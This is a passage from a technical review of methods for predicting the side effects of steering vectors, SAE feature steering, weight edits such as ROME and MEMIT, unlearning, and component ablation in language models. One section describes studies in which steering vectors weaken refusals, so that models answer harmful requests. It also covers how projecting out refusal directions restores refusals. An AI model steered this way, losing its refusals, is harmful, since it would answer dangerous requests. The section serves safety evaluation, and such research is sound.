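The published method also uses some steered data, because the researchers chose the strength of the ridge penalty on W by checking forecasts against the measured side effects of other behaviours. They added this step after the method with a fixed penalty did worse than the direct comparison of v and r on Gemma-3-12B. With the fixed penalty, the correlations for new vectors are 0.27, 0.33 and 0.35. These lower figures better indicate what to expect on a model for which nobody has measured any side effects.

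### How well the forecasts rank side effects

Ong and colleagues ran two kinds of held-out test. In one, they left out a steering vector and predicted its whole row of the matrix. In the other, they left out a measured behaviour and predicted its column. The table gives the range of average rank correlations over the three models:

| Method | What it needs | New vector | New measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
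| Cosine similarity | Steering vectors | 0.14–0.28 | 0.14–0.23 |
| Whitened cosine similarity | Steering vectors and unsteered text | 0.24–0.27 | 0.21–0.32 |
| Direct comparison of v and r | Unsteered text | 0.25–0.34 | 0.22–0.29 |
| Propagation forecast | Unsteered text, plus measured effects to tune W | 0.35–0.39 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Average effect on each measured behaviour | Measured effects of other vectors | 0.15–0.26 | 0.13–0.26 |
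| Effects copied from the nearest case | Measured effects of other vectors | 0.47–0.52 | 0.32–0.52 |

The propagation forecast beat plain cosine similarity in all six comparisons, and in five of them by more than chance would explain. It clearly beat whitened cosine similarity in four and tied in the other two. But its rankings are still rough. It puts two measured behaviours in the right order 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

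Measurement noise explains little of this. When the researchers measured the same vector's side effects on two separate halves of the prompts, the two rankings correlated at 0.52 to 0.70. From this they estimate that a perfect forecast could score 0.83 to 0.91 on the full set of prompts.

The figures in the table cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably in unsteered text. With all 67 included, the propagation forecast scored between 0.16 and 0.30. This was slightly below the direct comparison on Gemma-3-12B, and below the plain averages for new vectors on Gemma-3-4B.

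For new vectors, copying the measured effects of the most similar vector, as judged by cosine similarity, works best. A developer who has already measured a few dozen vectors on a model should therefore start from those records. Adding the propagation forecast to the copied effects improved the ranking further in all six comparisons, for example from 0.52 to 0.55 for new vectors on Gemma-3-12B. These results are consistent with the argument against cosine similarity. Two vectors that point in similar directions have similar effects on the model, so their rows in the matrix should look alike, but steering with one doesn't necessarily raise the behaviour the other was built to raise.

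### Which way, and how much

The top tenth of the propagation forecasts, ranked by predicted size, had the right sign 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time. The top tenth of forecasts from plain cosine similarity had the right sign 66%, 75% and 67% of the time, and the differences from the propagation forecasts are too small to rule out chance. The propagation forecast has a clearer advantage in coverage, because cosine similarity requires a working steering vector for the measured behaviour, and 19% to 28% of the flagged cases involved a behaviour without one.

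Flagging a tenth of the predictions caught only about a fifth of the largest tenth of side effects, but the forecast had the right sign for at least 90% of those it caught. Flagging half of the predictions caught 62% to 69% of these large effects, and the forecast had the right sign for 85% to 88% of those it caught.

A behaviour's average sensitivity, meaning how much it tends to change under other vectors, is a better guide to the size of a side effect than the propagation forecast. The choice of measured behaviour explained 34% to 49% of the variance in size, while the choice of vector explained only 5% to 15%. Some behaviours change under almost any steering and others hardly change at all. If a developer checks the five most sensitive behaviours for a new vector, on average between two and three of them will be among the largest tenth of side effects. That compares with one or two of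 the five that the propagation forecast ranks highest, and about 0.5 of five picked at random.

The average effect scores poorly in the table of rank correlations because those correlations take the sign of each effect into account. A behaviour that rises sharply under half the vectors and falls sharply under the rest has an average effect near zero, even though it is one of the first that a developer should check. So it makes sense to choose what to check by sensitivity and to use the propagation forecast for the likely direction. Estimating sensitivity requires measuring the effects of other vectors on the same model, but estimating one average per behaviour takes far fewer measurements than filling in the whole matrix.

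The same W can also help rank vectors by their total side effects. The length of Wv correlated with those totals at 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Part of this reflects the steering strengths, because the researchers had used disruptive vectors at lower strengths to keep the text coherent. Adjusting for strength lowered the correlations to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first no longer differs clearly from zero.

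### Screening SAE features before steering

An SAE has too many features to test each one for side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which ones would have few. The study covers 300 features from an existing SAE for each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added each feature's direction to the activation at the last token of short Wikipedia passages and measured two things.

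Stability measures whether the feature does the same thing in different contexts. If Δ is the list of changes in the logits in one context, then

stability = average over contexts of |cos(Δ, average Δ)|

If the changes in two contexts are (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0) and the stability is 0.89. For (2, 1) and (−1, 2), the stability is 0.71. Because the measure uses an absolute value, it misses reversals in a feature's effect. Changes of (3, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions, but their stability is 1. Duan therefore also reports a version that keeps the sign, which is 0 in this case.

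Collateral spread measures the side effects of steering a feature. It is the number of SAE features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the overall size of the change in the logits. Without the division, a feature would score well just because steering it did almost nothing.

Duan calculated the predictors for each feature without steering it. They describe

- the feature's direction, including its length and how close it lies to the directions of other features,
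- how often and how strongly the feature is active,
- how many other features are active at the same time,
- the direct effect of the direction on the logits.

The reasoning resembles a derivative forecast. Steering along a direction should disturb many later features if it overlaps with many of the directions those features respond to. The method combines the predictors using a ridge regression fitted to features whose side effects have been measured, so it needs trial interventions on other features of the same SAE.

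Averaged over eight measures of stability, effect size and spread, the regression without activation strength had a higher rank correlation than a forecast from frequency alone, by 0.39 for GPT-2, 0.42 for Pythia, 0.19 for Gemma and 0.45 for Llama. For signed stability, the regression's rank correlations were 0.55, 0.59, 0.40 and 0.45, in the same order. The best single predictor differed between models. Crowding among the feature directions best predicted how many later features were disturbed in GPT-2, while the size of the direct effect on the logits was the best predictor of this in Pythia and Llama. In Gemma, the strongest link was between signed stability and the length of the vector that the SAE uses to detect the feature.

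The more practical test was whether the regression could choose good features. Duan ranked features that the regression had not seen, took a group from the top ("clean") and a group from the bottom ("messy"), and steered with both on fresh passages. Each group had 25 to 32 features with similar predicted effect sizes. The table shows the main comparison for each model:

| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral spread, clean and messy | What held after correction for multiple tests |
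|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.61 and 0.54 | 3.49 and 4.01 | Stability; spread only under the more lenient correction |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 and 0.80 | 0.68 and 0.71 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 and 0.21 | 0.43 and 0.45 | Spread |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.28 | Spread |

Screening thus improved some measure in every setting, but not the same one each time, and a developer can't predict from the method which it will be. The Llama result is the most useful for current practice, because the clean features had 26% less spread and both groups affected the logits equally strongly. Stability on Gemma and Llama was so low that even clean features had quite different effects in different passages.

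The Gemma result is weaker than it looks in the table. A developer without a screening method would pick features at random, so the clean group should be compared with a random one. On Gemma, the two groups had practically the same collateral spread (0.433 and 0.434). The regression identified some slightly messy features to avoid, but no especially clean ones. On GPT-2, the clean group was significantly more stable than the random one, but its advantage in spread could be due to chance.

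The results also depended on the SAE and on the steering strength. When Duan replaced the Llama SAE with one four times as wide, the regression still predicted the measurements well, but the main screening comparison no longer showed a significant difference in either stability or spread. On GPT-2, doubling the steering strength removed the advantage in spread but not the one in stability. These measurements all concern a single next token and the features of another SAE, so they don't yet show that the chosen features produce fewer side effects in written answers.

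### Does overlap with safety-related directions forecast safety side effects?

Developers worry most that steering will change how the model handles harmful requests. A vector for a harmless trait may make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. A popular precaution is to compare the vector with a refusal direction, usually the difference between the mean activations on harmful and on harmless requests. A vector that points against the refusal direction should weaken refusals, and one at right angles to it should leave them unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether this comparison predicts the effect on refusals.

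The strongest evidence in favour comes from Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters toward various traits and measured how steering strength changed the share of harmful requests each model answered. In five models, this change correlated at −0.92 to −0.95 with the cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction, so vectors that pointed against the refusal direction weakened refusal. The smallest model showed no relationship (a correlation of 0.15).

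Those correlations are less reliable than they look. They come from whichever of the three test conditions showed the clearest effect. The p-value reported for the smallest model implies only about nine vectors per model, and the vectors fell into two groups, one aligned with refusal and one opposed to it. A correlation near −0.9 therefore shows mainly that the two groups differ. It is much weaker evidence that the cosine can rank vectors within a group, or vectors that overlap little with refusal.

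Ong and colleagues tested the same idea on 46 to 51 vectors per model and found no relationship that a developer could use. Each vector's cosine with their refusal direction should have correlated positively with the measured change in refusals, but the correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. None differs clearly from zero, and the upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals lie between 0.06 and 0.19, so a moderately useful positive relationship is unlikely in their data.

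Both teams tested a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference in their results, but they measured different outcomes. Li and colleagues counted answers to plainly harmful requests, some of them worded to get past refusals. Ong and colleagues scored how strictly the model refused across 96 prompts, only 16 of them borderline-harmful, and they note that this doesn't test resistance to deliberate attacks. The refusal directions also differed. Li and colleagues chose theirs from many candidates by how well it controlled refusals, while Ong and colleagues seem to have used the same construction as for their other 66 behaviours. Overlap might therefore predict large changes under pressure but not small changes in everyday use. This is a guess, because nobody has yet tested both outcomes with the same vectors.

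Li and colleagues also tested whether the overlap causes the changes by removing the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction and steering again. In the five larger models, this reduced the safety side effects by only 15% to 25% on average. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers can restore the removed component. Either would explain why the overlap correlates with the side effects but accounts for only a small part of them.

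Two of the same researchers took up this problem later in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026). They used optimisation to search for a direction whose removal from the steering vector would restore refusals without weakening the intended effect or making the model refuse harmless requests. On three models, removing the standard refusal direction undid 13%, 45% and 15% of the average increase in harmful answers. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of the increase on one model, and on the other two it brought harmful answers below the level of the unsteered model. The intended effect mostly survived. Much of the increase in harmful answers therefore came from a part of the vector that the usual overlap check doesn't examine. Finding the learned direction requires running the steered model, so this method can reduce the side effect but can't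 predict it beforehand.

On one of the three models, steering toward a trait and steering away from it both weakened refusals. Overlap with a single direction can't explain this, because reversing a vector reverses its overlap and should also reverse the effect. The earlier study could easily have missed such a case because it summarised each vector by the difference between the results at the two extreme strengths, which is zero if refusals weaken equally at both.

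Despite their different correlations, both sides of the dispute agree that a vector pointing strongly against a refusal direction deserves suspicion, but that a cosine near zero is no evidence that the vector is safe. The propagation forecast doesn't establish safety either. For ten safety-related behaviours, its rank correlations were only 0.11 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.07 on Qwen, lower than the 0.13 and 0.18 obtained by using each behaviour's average effect under other vectors as the prediction. Before deploying a vector, a developer still has to test the steered model on harmful and harmless requests, at every strength and in both directions that users will encounter.

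## Predicting what a weight edit will change elsewhere

Unlike a steering vector, which adds the same shift to every activation it is applied to, a weight edit changes a layer's output by an amount that depends on the input. For ROME, we can calculate that amount exactly at the edited layer.

### How much of an edit reaches another key

To make the edited subject's key k* return a new value v*, Meng and colleagues replace the MLP matrix W with

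W′ = W + r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), where r = v* − Wk*

Here r is the change in the layer's output for the edited key. C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text (they use Wikipedia), so it records which coordinates of a key tend to be large together. Multiplying the update by k* gives r, as intended. Multiplying it by any other key k gives

(W′ − W)k = r × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The output for every key therefore moves along the same direction r, and the fraction determines how far. The fraction depends only on C and the two keys, so a forecaster can calculate it before choosing the new answer.

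Take k* = (1, 0) and k = (0.6, 0.8). If C is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the fraction is the dot product of the two keys, 0.6. If C has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 off it, C⁻¹k* is proportional to (1, −0.6), and the fraction is 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12. The table adds two more keys:

| Other key k | Fraction if C is the identity | Fraction if C has 0.6 off the diagonal |
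|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.60 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.80 | 1.16 |

The fraction in the last column is the amount by which a key's first coordinate exceeds the value we would predict from its second. The key (0.6, 0.8) is close to the usual pattern, so its output changes little. The key (0.8, −0.6) combines a high first coordinate with a low second one, which is rare in ordinary text, and its output changes more than the edited key's output does. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to k*, yet its output moves in the direction opposite to the edit. The cosine between two keys can therefore be a poor guide to leakage.

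The formula also gives the typical size of the leak. Averaged over ordinary keys, the squared fraction is 1/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), which is 0.64 in the example, compared with 1 for an update that ignored C. On average, k*ᵀC⁻¹k* equals the number of coordinates in a key, about 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. For a subject with that average value, a typical unrelated key would get about 1/80 of the change (the square root of 1/6,400).

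Measurements on other subjects are consistent with edits having a small effect beyond their target. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false facts to insert. For each edit, it includes prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is still correct. After an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, for example, it should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. The share of these prompts on which the model gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one fell from 78.1% to 75.4% in GPT-2 XL and from 83.0% to 78.9% in GPT-J.

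### From the edited layer to the answer

The result is exact because the model computes the keys before it applies W, so a ROME edit to W can't change them. MEMIT edits successive layers, so its edit to one layer can change the keys at later layers.

Even an exact result for one layer doesn't determine the final answer, because two prompts can receive the same change and respond differently. In "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle was designed by", the key at the end of the subject is identical because later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the fraction is 1. The change r has to replace Seattle with Paris in the first prompt without changing the architect in the second. The result depends on how later layers use r in each context and on how far the original answer led the alternatives. If the architect's name leads by 5 logits and the edit reduces that lead by 3,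 the model still gives the name, but a lead of 2 would not be enough. The edited matrix also acts at every other token of the prompt, and each token has its own fraction.

A derivative can give a rough estimate of the missing step. If g is the gradient of an output measure with respect to the layer's output at one token, the first-order forecast of the measure's change for that token is the fraction times g · r. If the fraction is 0.12 and g · r = −5, the measure should fall by about 0.6.

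Tests that include other facts about the edited subject find far more damage than CounterFact does. Four of the six tasks in RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, cover facts that should change along with the edit. For instance, if an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, he should also become the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. The other two tasks cover facts that should stay the same. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied five editing methods to GPT-J and tested both kinds of fact. On average, the edited models gave the correct new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should change, but their answers went from correct to wrong for 64.7% of the facts that should stay the same.

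We would expect this contrast with CounterFact based on the keys, although the two tests also count damage differently. AlphaEdit, which leaves the layer's output unchanged for a stored set of ordinary keys, did worst, breaking 71.2% of the facts to be preserved. A likely reason is that no such constraint can protect a fact that has the same key as the edited one.

Partial overlap between keys also requires a larger update. Suppose an update must change the output for the edited key k* by r without changing the output for another key, and the cosine between the two keys is d. The update can then use only the part of k* at right angles to the other key, whose length is √(1 − d²) times that of k*. It must therefore be at least 1/√(1 − d²) times as large as an unconstrained update, which is 1.7 times for a cosine of 0.8 and 7 times for 0.99.

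Huang and colleagues also found that edits broke more facts when the keys of those facts were close to the edited key. The clearest warning sign was a dense cluster of facts that were supposed to stay the same. For facts that were supposed to change, edits succeeded more often when the keys were moderately close, but success was sometimes lower when the keys were very close and the new answers differed. These are correlations in naturally occurring groups of facts, so they don't establish what causes the damage.

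### Gradient similarity

We can also compare two facts without knowing which layer an edit will change. Let L be the loss on a fact, meaning the negative log-probability of its answer. A small training step on fact x changes the parameters by −η∇Lₓ, where η is the step size. To first order, the loss on another fact y then changes by

∇L_y · (−η∇Lₓ) = −η(∇Lₓ · ∇L_y)

With gradients (3, 1) and (1, 2), the dot product is 5, so a step with η = 0.01 lowers the loss on y by 0.05. If the gradient for y is (−1, 1) instead of (1, 2), the dot product is −2 and the same step raises the loss by 0.02.

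For a single MLP matrix and one token position, the gradient of the loss is the product gkᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients splits into two factors:

(gₓ · g_y) × (kₓ · k_y)

The overlap between the keys controls how much of the change spreads, as in ROME. The other factor shows whether moving the layer's output in one direction helps with both facts.

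Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, introduced GradSim, the cosine between the gradients of two answers' probabilities. One example pairs Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship, "United States", with his language, "English". They edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, and found that GradSim correlated with how well related facts in RippleEdits updated, at up to 0.85. However, the results fell into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues interpret as successful and unsuccessful edits, so part of the correlation may only reflect the gap between the clusters. GradSim's derivation also assumes a small training step, whereas ROME makes a large change in one layer. GradSim also uses the gradients of the old answers, although the edit promotes a new one.

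An edit can produce a logically wrong answer even when GradSim is high. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, the models also completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the fact and its negation were very similar, so GradSim correctly predicted that the change would spread to the negated sentence, but not whether the new answer would be correct. Qin and colleagues attribute the failures they studied to low similarity, which doesn't explain this one.

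Qin and colleagues edited facts in Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, in one language and asked about them in the other. GradSim between the two languages was mostly near zero, and the edited model performed poorly. In another type of failure, the model gave the new answer to a different question, such as "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. In such cases, the edited fact's gradient was more similar to the gradient of the wrong answer than to that of the right one, "Arabic".

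GradSim's more serious problem is that it gives developers little help in predicting which other facts an edit will break. On the two RippleEdits tasks where facts should stay the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's probability. They see this as confirmation that GradSim is specific to facts that ought to change.

### Similarity between activations: CLaRE

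CLaRE needs only the activations from an ordinary run. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, define it as the cosine similarity between two facts' activations at the last token of each subject:

CLaRE(x, y) = cos(hₓ, h_y)

In each model, they use only the deepest layer that causal tracing (the patching method with noised subject names) had linked to factual recall. This is layer 9 in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B and layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.

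Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects from three existing datasets. For each model they chose 1,000 pairs, each with one fact to edit and one control fact that should stay unchanged. They made the edits with five methods: ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE and RECT. They then measured the change in the control fact in two ways, as the absolute change in the log-probability of its original answer and as the length of the change in the whole vector of logits. The table gives the range of rank correlations over the five methods:

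| Model | CLaRE, answer's log-probability | GradSim, answer's log-probability | CLaRE, all logits | GradSim, all logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54–0.56 |
| GPT-J | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.60 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.39–0.47 |

CLaRE did better in every comparison and was 2.7 times as fast on average. For Llama 3, it stores about 16 kilobytes per fact, compared with 32 gigabytes for a full gradient. This makes it practical to compare every pair of facts in a large collection.

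But CLaRE ranks only the size of a change and can't predict whether the control fact's answer becomes more or less likely. Both measures of change ignore direction, which puts GradSim at a disadvantage. A strongly negative GradSim implies a large change in the unwanted direction, but a ranking by GradSim puts that pair at the bottom. The measure based on all logits can also be misleading, because adding 1 to every logit in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens produces a change of length 224 without affecting any probability.

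The correlations are probably higher than a developer would see in practice. The researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of logit shifts in a trial edit with AlphaEdit, and a wide spread of outcomes tends to raise a correlation. The figures for Llama 3 are also uncertain, because a layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs gives correlations with the logit shift of only 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results.

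CLaRE may be most useful as a filter. Control facts with a similarity below about 0.7 hardly changed, while changes above that level rose sharply and varied widely. Most pairs in the full collection scored between 0.2 and 0.6, so a cutoff of 0.7 would remove most facts from the list to check. The list would still be long for some facts, such as Kate Winslet's citizenship, which in GPT-J scored above 0.7 with 1,257 others, about 11% of the collection.

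A high similarity score doesn't guarantee a large effect. When an edit to GPT-2 XL changed Denmark's capital to London, the log-probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital changed by only 0.07, despite a similarity score of 0.88. After an edit to the official language of the "Italian Republic", the log-probability for the official language of the "Dutch Republic" changed by 2.12, which Baser and colleagues also describe as minimal. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the answer's probability changed roughly eightfold, which many developers would want to know about.

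### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to help choose ROME's layer, and reported that edits worked best at roughly the layers and tokens where tracing found large effects. They compared averages over many facts, which can agree even if tracing an individual fact gives no information about where to edit it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the relationship fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. To measure the intended effect, they used the rewrite score:

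(probability of new answer after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

An increase from 0.02 to 0.90 gives a score of 0.88/0.98 = 0.90. The tracing effect is the share of the original answer's lost probability that returns when clean activations around the layer replace the noised ones.

Facts with a large tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to edit there, which suggests that tracing doesn't show where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

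Those percentages are hard to interpret because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer, so there is little variation elsewhere for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship when they measured success on paraphrases or damage to similar subjects. They repeated the test with four editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

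The clearest positive relationship appeared in an artificial task that closely resembled causal tracing, in which the researchers edited the model to give the correct answer even with noise added to the subject's name. When they edited by fine-tuning, tracing explained a further 3% of the variance. Their explanation is that tracing shows where a fact's information is present during a run, but an edit's success depends on where a change can override that information. An edit before or after the traced layers can still override it, because each layer adds to a running sum.

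Later work still doesn't support using tracing to find the best layer for editing a particular fact. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, skips tracing and uses ROME at the default layer in a standard software package. The CLaRE results support using tracing to forecast an edit's side effects, but they don't show where an edit will succeed. When Baser and colleagues tried every layer, similarity at the deepest traced layer predicted ripple effects with a correlation within 1 percentage point of the best at any layer. But a layer one third of the way through the network, chosen without tracing, was within 1.5 points.

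### How damage spreads across topics

CLaRE compares a model's internal representations of individual facts. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how damage varies with distance in meaning from the target topic, which requires no access to the activations. Its experiments cover unlearning, which trains a model to lose knowledge of a topic. Unlearning usually changes far more parameters than ROME does, so small edits may cause a different pattern of damage.

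One benchmark is built from WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 questions about dangerous biology that cover 584 topics. A separate model, which turns text into vectors, finds the 1,000 Wikipedia articles nearest to each topic. A language model then writes questions from these articles, 352,961 in all. The ripple curve plots the average drop in accuracy after a weight edit against distance from the target topic. If accuracy falls from 70% to 40% on closely related topics and from 70% to 65% on distant ones, the curve falls from 30 points to 5.

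All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B reduced accuracy most on topics close to the target. With some methods, accuracy recovered gradually as topics became more distant, while others caused large losses even on distant topics. Tests on general knowledge had suggested minimal losses for the same methods, so testing only the target and a broad, unrelated set of questions can miss much of the damage.

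The shape of the curve may help with forecasts for new models. Rinberg and colleagues ran two of the methods, ELM and RMU, on other model families. ELM's curves were nearly identical across four families, and RMU's were nearly identical across two. A developer who plans to use either method on a similar model could therefore start from an existing curve. The case for doing this is weaker for the other six methods, which they didn't compare across families. The stopping point also matters, because accuracy declined steadily as RMU training continued, but with ELM it fell sharply and then partly recovered.

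The models lost much less accuracy on questions about neighbouring topics than on the original WMDP-Bio questions. The researchers conclude that unlearning suppresses answers to particular questions more than the knowledge behind them. Since a language model wrote the neighbouring questions, differences in difficulty or style might explain part of the gap. In the researchers' study with crowd workers, the questions didn't become harder with distance from the original topics, but they may still have been easier than the WMDP-Bio originals.

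A ripple curve is an average, so it doesn't show which facts at a given distance will change. Baser and colleagues emphasise that edits can also affect facts with no obvious connection in meaning to the edited fact. A developer can choose test topics by their distance in meaning from the edited fact, and use CLaRE to find individual facts that a search by topic would miss.

### Damage from many edits

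A single edit can occasionally ruin a model, leaving it to repeat one word endlessly. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) applied individual ROME edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL and found a separate cluster with unusually large updates, a known sign of such failures. The size of an update follows from the ROME formula:

|r| × |C⁻¹k*| / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

A developer can calculate the size of the edit after finding v* but before changing the weights, and reject the edit if that size is far outside the usual range.

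When edits follow one another, each starts from the weights that the last one left. In the simplest case, where C is the identity, the ROME formula implies

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (|new value|² − |old value|²) / |k*|²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. The weights therefore grow whenever the new values are longer than the ones they replace. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) predicts that this sum grows exponentially on average, and a straight-line fit to its logarithm supports the prediction. If each edit added 0.1%, for example, the sum would be 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and 148 times after 5,000. Measuring the growth over a short series of edits would then give a forecast for a longer one.

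The risk from the next edit also depends on how evenly a matrix stretches its inputs. The condition number is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, so a matrix that stretches one direction by 4 and another by 2 has a condition number of 2. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) proves that this number sets an upper limit on how much the next edit can disturb other associations. The number rose rapidly with every editing method in the study and was far above its starting value after 200 edits. The 201st edit could therefore do much more harm than the first, though the actual harm may be much smaller than the limit.

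A model's abilities can decline suddenly even when these measures grow steadily. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) applied 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100. It tracked the directions that the edited matrix stretches most, because the model's general abilities depend heavily on them. These directions stayed almost unchanged in the early rounds, then changed sharply after about round 15, as the model collapsed. A developer tracking them over the first 1,000 edits would have seen little warning of the collapse.

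The number of edits alone is also a poor predictor, because some methods keep working through far more edits than others. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) compared StableEdit and UltraEdit, two methods designed for long series of edits, on Qwen2.5-7B. At around 400,000 edits, the condition number of a covariance matrix used in the editing rose temporarily, and UltraEdit's results worsened noticeably while StableEdit's did not. A safe limit measured with one method therefore doesn't apply to another, and a developer making a long series of edits has to keep testing the model's general abilities along the way.

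## Predictors trained on trial interventions

A developer can also run a sample of interventions on the model, fit a predictor to the outcomes, and apply it to untested interventions. The simplest version predicts that a new steering vector will have the same side effects as the most similar vector already measured. Ong and colleagues got their best forecasts for new vectors this way. SteerBoost and the method of correcting attribution patching with a few exact measurements also use trial results. Other methods are meant to cover far more cases, such as every possible combination of a network's parts.

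### Component modelling

Shah and colleagues define component modelling as predicting a network's output on one input after someone removes any chosen set of its components. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), has two steps:

1. Pick a random set containing a fixed share of the components, set their weights to zero, run the network on the input and record the output. Repeat this many thousands of times with new random sets.
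2. Fit a linear regression of the output on which components remained.

The fitted predictor is

predicted output = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

where xᵢ is 1 if component i remains and 0 if it is removed. The coefficient wᵢ estimates how much component i contributes, so the forecast for a new set just leaves out the coefficients of the removed components. The output is the margin, meaning the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other answer. It is positive when the network is right.

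The researchers tested COAR on three image classifiers and two language models. GPT-2 predicted the next tokens of simple stories, and Phi-2 answered yes-or-no questions about a passage. The last column gives the average correlation between forecast and measured outputs, for sets that were not in the fit but had the same size as those in the trials:

| Network and dataset | Components | Removed per trial | Trials per input | Correlation |
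|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet images | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet images | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 | Above all baselines |
| GPT-2, TinyStories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, BoolQ | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

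A correlation of 0.65 means the predictions explain 42% of the variance in the output. Noise can't explain the rest, because running the same altered network twice gives the same result. On CIFAR-10, using a fifth of the trials lowered the correlation only from about 0.70 to 0.65, so more trials would probably add little there. The main limit is likely the assumption that contributions are additive.

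The forecasts also get worse when the new sets are larger than those in the trials. For the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.70 when 12.5% of the filters were removed and to 0.68 at 15%. For Phi-2, it fell from 0.66 to 0.58 when the share removed doubled from 2.5% to 5%. Coefficients fitted with 5% removed worked better for small sets than those fitted with 10% removed, but worse for large ones.

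An alternative is to remove each component by itself and add up the effects. On ResNet-50, this gave a correlation of only 0.34, and a first-order forecast from derivatives did no better. A likely reason for COAR's advantage is that every trial removes 1,136 filters together, so the regression estimates what each filter contributes when many others are missing, as they are in the test. COAR's larger number of trials doesn't explain the advantage, because it still did better with 20,000 runs, which is a fifth of its usual number and fewer than the 22,720 needed to remove each filter once.

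### Components that back each other up

Adding up contributions fails when one component can replace another. Suppose a network has three components, A, B and C, and its output is

2 × max(a, b) + c

where each letter is 1 if the component is present and 0 if it is not. The intact output is 3. Removing A changes nothing, because B does the same job, and removing B changes nothing, because A does. Removing C lowers the output by 1. A forecast that adds these single effects is exactly right for every single removal, but it predicts no change when A and B both go, and the true drop is 2.

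Random trials help only a little if they seldom remove both. Suppose each trial removes every component independently with probability p. With 1 for "removed" and 0 for "present", the least-squares forecast of the drop is

2p × (A removed) + 2p × (B removed) + (C removed) − 2p²

The coefficient of A is 2p because removing A causes a 2-point drop if B is also missing, which happens with probability p, and no drop otherwise.

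| Removed | True drop | Sum of single effects | Regression, p = 5% | Regression, p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.5 |
| A and B | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 1 | 1.20 | 2.5 |

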